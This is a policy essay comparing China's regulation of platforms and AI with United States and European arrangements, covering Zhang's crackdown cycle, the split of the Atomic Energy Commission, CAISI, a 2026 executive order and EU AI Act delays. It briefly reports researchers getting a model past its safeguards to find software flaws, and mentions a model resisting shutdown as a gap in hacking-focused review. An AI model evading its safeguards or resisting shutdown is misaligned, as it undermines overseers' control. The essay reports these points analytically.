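Leniency also had benefits. Alipay, the payment service of the online retailer Alibaba, held a shopper's money until the goods arrived, so strangers could trade safely. It began in a legal grey area, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, said he was prepared to go to jail for it. The central bank recognised such services in 2010. A stricter regulator might have stopped a service that became very useful to Chinese commerce.

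Regulators were just as tolerant of practices that did more harm. Alibaba and its rival Tencent made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authority. Both used an offshore ownership structure that no agency wanted to review, for fear of appearing to approve it. In 2015 the retailer JD.com complained that Alibaba was making merchants choose between the two platforms, but the authority did not open a formal antitrust case for five years. After drivers raped and murdered passengers, the ride-hailing company Didi shut down its carpooling service and several cities tightened their rules, but national policy stayed the same. In May 2020, the State Council still promised a "cautious and tolerant" approach to platforms in its annual report.

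### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma accused state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality in a speech in Shanghai. Ant, Alibaba's finance affiliate, was then preparing the largest share listing in history. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange halted the listing.

Regulators reasonably worried that Ant bore little of the loss if borrowers defaulted, because banks supplied almost 98 percent of the money for the small loans it arranged. The day before the halt, regulators proposed that online lenders fund at least 30 percent of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant's typical share of a 10,000-yuan loan would have risen from about 200 yuan to at least 3,000.

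Other agencies soon took action too. In December the antitrust authority opened a case against Alibaba over the practice JD.com had complained about, and in April 2021 it fined the company almost $2.8 billion. The authority and three other bodies then summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct similar conduct. That July, two days after Didi listed in New York, the CAC announced an investigation into the company's data security, and it had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores. The CAC had reportedly advised Didi to delay the listing. According to Carnegie, the government also devastated the for-profit tutoring industry in these years.

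The authorities began to relax their crackdown in late 2022, when it had frightened investors and the economy was weak. Premier Li Qiang later pledged support for platforms, but Zuo notes in *Support or regulate?* that rules on algorithms were tightening at the same time.

The government kept much of what it had gained in the crackdown. The antitrust bureau had risen in rank and planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150. State-backed funds had bought "golden shares", small stakes that give the government more control over content and business decisions. Caixin's *China's Tech Price Wars Demand a Smarter Referee* (2025) describes a costly delivery price war, after which regulators began a new campaign against destructive competition. Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) reports that they drew up a list of 49 banned practices and tried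 it first on hotels and restaurants.

### Zhang's cycle, step by step

Zhang argues that such swings result from the way Chinese government works. Her account has roughly six steps:

1. Leaders announce that they want an industry to grow. They leave the details to agencies, whose officials depend on their superiors for promotion and so avoid slowing growth.
2. Companies expand into gaps in the law. They hire former regulators and give politically connected investors early stakes, so that powerful people have a reason to protect them.
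3. Bad news is slow to reach the top. Censorship muffles customers' complaints, and officials afraid of making mistakes have little reason to report trouble.
4. The problem grows until leaders see a threat to stability and intervene.
5. Agencies compete to act. Being strict shows loyalty, and can win an agency more powers, money and staff. Courts rarely restrain them, so they tend to go too far.
6. Investors do not expect companies to be able to resist the state, so they sell at any sign of hostility. Growth suffers, and leaders return to leniency.

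The first five steps come from Zhang's 2022 article. The market's role is clearer in later work, including The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview about Zhang's 2024 book *High Wire*.

The crackdown is good evidence for the fifth step. The central bank published draft payment rules that mentioned breaking up dominant companies, although it had no power to enforce the antitrust law, which did not provide for break-ups. The antitrust authority fined Alibaba and also sent it 16 requests, some on matters far from antitrust, such as data protection. The CAC's once-obscure cybersecurity review office became the gatekeeper for foreign listings.

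Zhang's third step is less convincing. The central bank was drafting stricter rules for companies such as Ant by 2018, and a vice premier had headed a committee on financial risk since 2017. Some senior officials therefore knew about the danger, and may have accepted it for the sake of growth. In China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*, the scholar Lizhi Liu calls the government's approach to e-commerce "strategic nonregulation", which also suggests that it was deliberate. Better reporting would help if leaders are uninformed, but it would do little if they have decided to wait.

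### Does the cycle fit both industries?

P2P lending fits the first four steps well, but the government never became lenient again. China's leaders probably lost little by closing the websites, since they were not counting on P2P companies to compete with the United States. The sixth step seems to require an industry whose decline would worry them, as a decline in AI would.

The expectation that rules tighten abruptly after visible harm only partly fits each industry. In P2P lending, detailed rules followed Ezubao's collapse within about seven months, but closing the industry took another four years. The platform crackdown was much more abrupt, but no disaster at Ant prompted it. Regulators feared what Ant's lending might lead to, partly because of the P2P frauds. Visible harm in one industry can evidently lead to tighter rules in a neighbouring one. The expectation fits better if it allows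 for this, but it is also harder to disprove, because some nearby industry has usually had a scandal.

Carnegie's rival account, that leaders tighten control when they feel confident, explains the crackdown on internet platforms better than the closure of P2P lenders. The platform crackdown began when leaders felt strong. But the authorities were already closing P2P lenders between 2017 and early 2020, when, according to Carnegie, they barely regulated AI. P2P lending differed from AI in those years in that it had already ruined many investors.

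### Was the crackdown about political power?

Many Western commentators saw the crackdown as the Communist Party reasserting control over private business. The timing supports this view, because the exchange halted Ant's listing ten days after Ma's speech. A government inquiry had also found that politically connected investors held stakes in Ant through a complex ownership structure. Zhang herself thinks the CAC timed its announcement of the Didi investigation to punish the company for ignoring its advice.

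However, the central bank began trying to regulate Ant two years before the speech, and the case against Alibaba concerned a complaint from 2015. A campaign aimed only at Ma would hardly have extended to Didi or to Tencent's music business. That breadth rules out a purely personal campaign, but not an attempt by the party to control every large company, which would have been just as broad. The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* also expresses caution about explaining Chinese policy by leaders' private interests and feuds.

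Politics probably determined when the crackdown began, but much of what the agencies did was a response to complaints that had been neglected for years. The golden shares are the best evidence of a lasting political aim because they give the government influence over content, which has little to do with antitrust or financial risk.

### What the cycle implies for AI

In an interview in The Strategist, Zhang warns that lax AI rules today could lead to a regulatory crisis later. Several early steps toward such a crisis are already visible in AI. Leaders want growth, and the state invests in the companies it regulates. Zhang also cites evidence that intense competition has led Chinese AI companies to give safety lower priority. In the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, she writes that the market's reaction to the last crackdown makes strict AI rules harder to impose.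 According to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, she thinks a massive abuse of AI that threatened social stability could bring a sudden change in regulation.

Public chatbots, unlike P2P lending platforms, undergo CAC testing before launch. Officials therefore know more about them than they knew about Ezubao, but mostly about their content. Suppose criminals used the chatbot made by Lakeside, the invented start-up, to write messages that tricked pensioners out of their savings. Each victim might report a small loss to a different police station. The filing tests would not measure the total loss, and leaders might not learn of the problem until it was very large.

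Yukyung Yeo, reviewing *High Wire* in *Pacific Affairs*, leaves open whether AI will follow the cycle. Yeo doubts that American caution about regulating AI will make China lenient, because the CAC is politically powerful and strictly controls online content.

The state's growing role as a shareholder could also change the cycle. In Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, recorded in 2026, Zhang and the business scholar Alex Yang compare the Chinese state to a company like Apple, which sets standards and lets private firms compete within them. According to the podcast's notes, the National AI Fund holds a small voting stake in DeepSeek. Such a stake might give officials better information about the company, but it would also give them another reason to protect it.

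Official slogans are a poor guide to when a crackdown is coming. The State Council was still promising tolerance five months before Ant's listing was halted. The central bank's work on stricter rules was a better sign, because that agency would have had to rescue banks if loans went bad. For AI, comparable warnings might come from the police, who deal with fraud, or the security ministry, which worries about hacking. Attacks in the official press would be a later sign, as when a newspaper affiliated with the central bank rebutted Ma's speech point by point in the days before the halt. A rush of overlapping drafts from several agencies would suggest that they had begun competing to act.

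The CAC and four other agencies issued the rules on AI companions, which the University of Cologne dates to 10 April 2026. The rules cover one kind of product, so they look more like China's usual step-by-step rule-making than the start of a campaign.

### The danger of waiting for harm

Waiting to regulate can be sensible because regulators learn which rules they need and avoid banning a service that could become as successful as Alipay. But this works only if the first failure is small enough to serve as a warning.

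Suppose that precautions cost 1 billion yuan a year and would prevent an accident that has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. If the accident would cost 10 billion yuan, the expected loss is 0.5 billion a year, and waiting is cheaper. If it would cost 1 trillion yuan, the expected loss is 50 billion a year, and taking precautions is far cheaper. Because the chance of an accident is the same in both cases, officials could not tell from several years without one which risk they faced.

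Even a clear warning may not be enough, since far larger losses in P2P lending followed Ezubao. Those losses were at least financial, and the police could recover some of the money. Zhang's comparison with Covid-19 is more worrying for AI. Local officials in Wuhan ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks. China curbed infections within months once national leaders acted, but the virus had already spread. If a dangerous open-weight AI model got out, the authorities could shut down its developer within days but could not delete the copies on other people's computers.

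## The United States and the European Union as comparison cases

Lenient regulators and late crackdowns are evidence about developmental states only if they are less common elsewhere. The United States and the European Union have no pilot agency, and scholars usually class both as regulatory states. Yet each has given single bodies the job of both promoting a technology and keeping it safe. Both also believe they are in an AI race, so comparing them with developmental states can test the rival explanation that any state in such a race goes easy on its own companies.

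### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible in the United States and required the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress had created in 1946, both to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the regulators tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. This is the joint mandate described by the placement expectation, but Johnson used the United States as his main example of the opposite of a developmental state.

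During the 1960s critics charged that the commission's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. The commission put regulation under its own director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different site from the promoters in 1963, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. In 1973 the commission itself asked for a legal separation. By then, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supporters of nuclear power wanted the split as much as its critics did. Supporters presumably hoped that people would trust reactors more if someone other than the promoter judged them safe.

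President Ford signed the law dividing the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974. The five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two successor bodies. The Energy Research and Development Administration became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

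No disaster at a nuclear power plant had forced Congress to act. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island came in 1979, more than four years after the split, whereas Japan separated the two jobs only after Fukushima. Industrial aims contributed to the split, because the 1973 oil crisis had given the government a reason to want a bigger energy research agency. In two other American industries, reform followed a disaster. Congress removed the aviation regulator's duty to promote air travel after the ValuJet crash of 1996, and the government broke up the agency that both leased and policed offshore oil fields after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

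### An AI safety body that promotes AI

The United States has since created another joint mandate. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the centre was to pay more attention to AI's commercial potential while still testing systems for safety. A presentation by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), lists five priorities. Three are spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad and tracking competition with China, and the other two are secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

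The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cannot stop a release, but it does have access to the models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. South Korea's institute still struggles to get such access.

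### Voluntary access, then a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. These provisions cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing, under a clause in the order.

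The race account explains the order well. The order's opening paragraph credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A critic quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said the main change from the leaked draft was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30.

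Ten days later the government restricted foreign nationals' access to an American company's AI models, which the race account does not obviously predict. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected cybersecurity defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls.

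It is doubtful that the danger justified the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The company has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the letter gave no details that anyone could use to check the company's account.

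It is also unclear who made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the government had evaluated the risk itself, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as only peripherally involved and attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter.

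The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using rules about foreign military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

### A licence in all but name

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June to only a small group of partners. The government reportedly approved a broad release on 8 July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress recounts these events and argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though none did alone. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which rarely agrees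 with the Center, also calls the result licensing in disguise. Kessler nearly conceded this when he told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary route.

This looks much like MITI's administrative guidance, since American developers now know that the Commerce Department can take away their foreign customers. When the department lifted the controls, it kept the power to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments, which according to DW included cooperating on protocols for future models.

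In one respect, the American arrangement is more opaque than China's filing system. Lakeside, the invented start-up, can read the standard its chatbot has to meet, but an American start-up may not know what its model has to pass, because the threshold is classified and the White House has kept the framework private. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

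The order's coverage is narrow, though. Its test concerns hacking, so a model that resisted shutdown but was mediocre at hacking might escape review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift from making AI safe to making it secure against attackers. The framework also does not cover released open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government.

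### Does a race make a state lenient?

The June letter is consistent with the race account, even though it meant that a government that badly wanted to stay ahead took one of its best models off the market. The letter was aimed at foreigners, and a government in a race would try to keep technology from its rivals. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

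GPT-5.6 is a better counterexample, because the government asked for a delay that kept most American customers waiting too, and no accident had prompted the request. A defender of the race account could reply that the state is lenient about harm to its own public and strict about anything a rival might use against it. This reply fits the focus on hacking, but it also makes the account much harder to refute, because almost any strict measure can be described as security against rivals.

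Politics may explain part of the episode. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calls the June directive a "standardless export letter" based partly on personality conflicts. Neither a race nor an industrial policy would produce such conflicts.

### What Europe postponed and what it kept

The European Union relaxed its rules by ordinary legislation. Under its AI Act, companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending or marking exams must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. In 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay.

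| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Start after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Notices on chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged, with a few extra months for existing systems to add hidden marks |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
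| AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission also had a practical argument, because Europe's standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed to comply, much as South Korea's ministry was late with its notices. But two months before the proposal, Mario Draghi had called for a pause on the high-risk rules. His 2024 report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, so unfinished standards were hardly the only motive.

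The Commission first wanted the start date to depend on its own finding that the standards were ready, subject to a final deadline. Legislators set fixed dates instead, so European officials cannot prolong the delay by themselves, whereas South Korea's ministry suspended its fines by announcement.

The duties that Europe kept fall mainly on the developers of the largest models, most of them American. They must test their models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four risks they must assess. Europe therefore eased the rules for many European firms but did little for the foreign firms developing the most advanced models. This is consistent both with protecting European industry and with believing that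 the largest models are the most dangerous.

The European Union also combines AI oversight and industrial policy in one department. The European Commission's digital department includes the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it funds AI research and computing centres for start-ups.

### Courts, newspapers and parliaments

The strongest remaining contrast with China is what happens after a government acts. Anthropic published its objections on the day the letter arrived, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In China, Jack Ma's public criticism of state banks probably hastened the halt to Ant's share sale. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada quickly sued to overturn the US directive, and members of both parties questioned Kessler in July. Journalists also obtained details of the framework that the White House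 would not publish. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that reviewers must keep the models in high-security systems and log everyone who uses them.

Congress can also do for AI what it did for nuclear power. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight under a civilian-led framework. A House Science Committee draft (2026) provides for a study of whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department.

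Anthropic got the models back by negotiating and making promises, not through any of these checks. An article in the law journal Just Security argues that courts would promptly stop a compulsory permit system without a statute behind it. That is probably right, but a judge has nothing to strike down if a company agrees to wait.

Lawsuits by injured users have had more effect on products. Parents sued Character.AI, an American maker of companion chatbots, over harm to their children, including a teenager's suicide. In late 2025 the company stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters, though pressure from politicians and regulators also contributed. In Europe, new rules extend strict liability for defective products to software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault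 in AI cases.

The United States and the European Union differ less from developmental states in their use of state finance than they once did. China's National AI Fund holds a stake in DeepSeek, while the leading American developers rely mostly on private money. But the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and European governments are paying for AI computing centres.

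Most of these differences concern democracy more than development. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also have independent courts, a free press and elected parliaments, and Japanese judges have stopped nuclear reactors from operating. These checks separate China and Vietnam from the other states far more clearly than they separate developmental states from regulatory ones.

### Which expectations still separate the two types

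Where a government places safety oversight is a poor predictor of how strict that oversight will be. The Atomic Energy Commission, CAISI and Europe's AI Office all combined promotion with safety work, and the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business, forced the withdrawal. A joint mandate evidently does not prevent officials from being strict when they see a threat to national security.

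The timing of rules and the separation of regulators from promoters also do not distinguish developmental states from the United States and the European Union. The EU postponed rules to help its companies compete, as a state in the middle of catch-up might. American governments have separated regulators from promoters both after disasters and without them. Separation therefore does not require a disaster, and the sequence seen at Fukushima, where separation followed one, is not unique to Asia.

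The evidence on selectivity is mixed. The duties Europe has postponed include protections against biased hiring and unfair lending, scattered harms that a growth-minded government would be expected to neglect first. However, Europe requires more of developers on loss of control than any of the Asian states has yet enforced. China's emphasis on political speech distinguishes it from Japan and South Korea as well as from the United States and Europe.

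Policy instruments distinguish the types of state best, mostly because the European Union has outright bans, fixed dates and fines tied to turnover. People in the United States can still sue over injuries, but federal oversight of the most capable models has moved towards the official discretion that Johnson admired in Japan. An American developer planning a launch now has reason to consult officials first.
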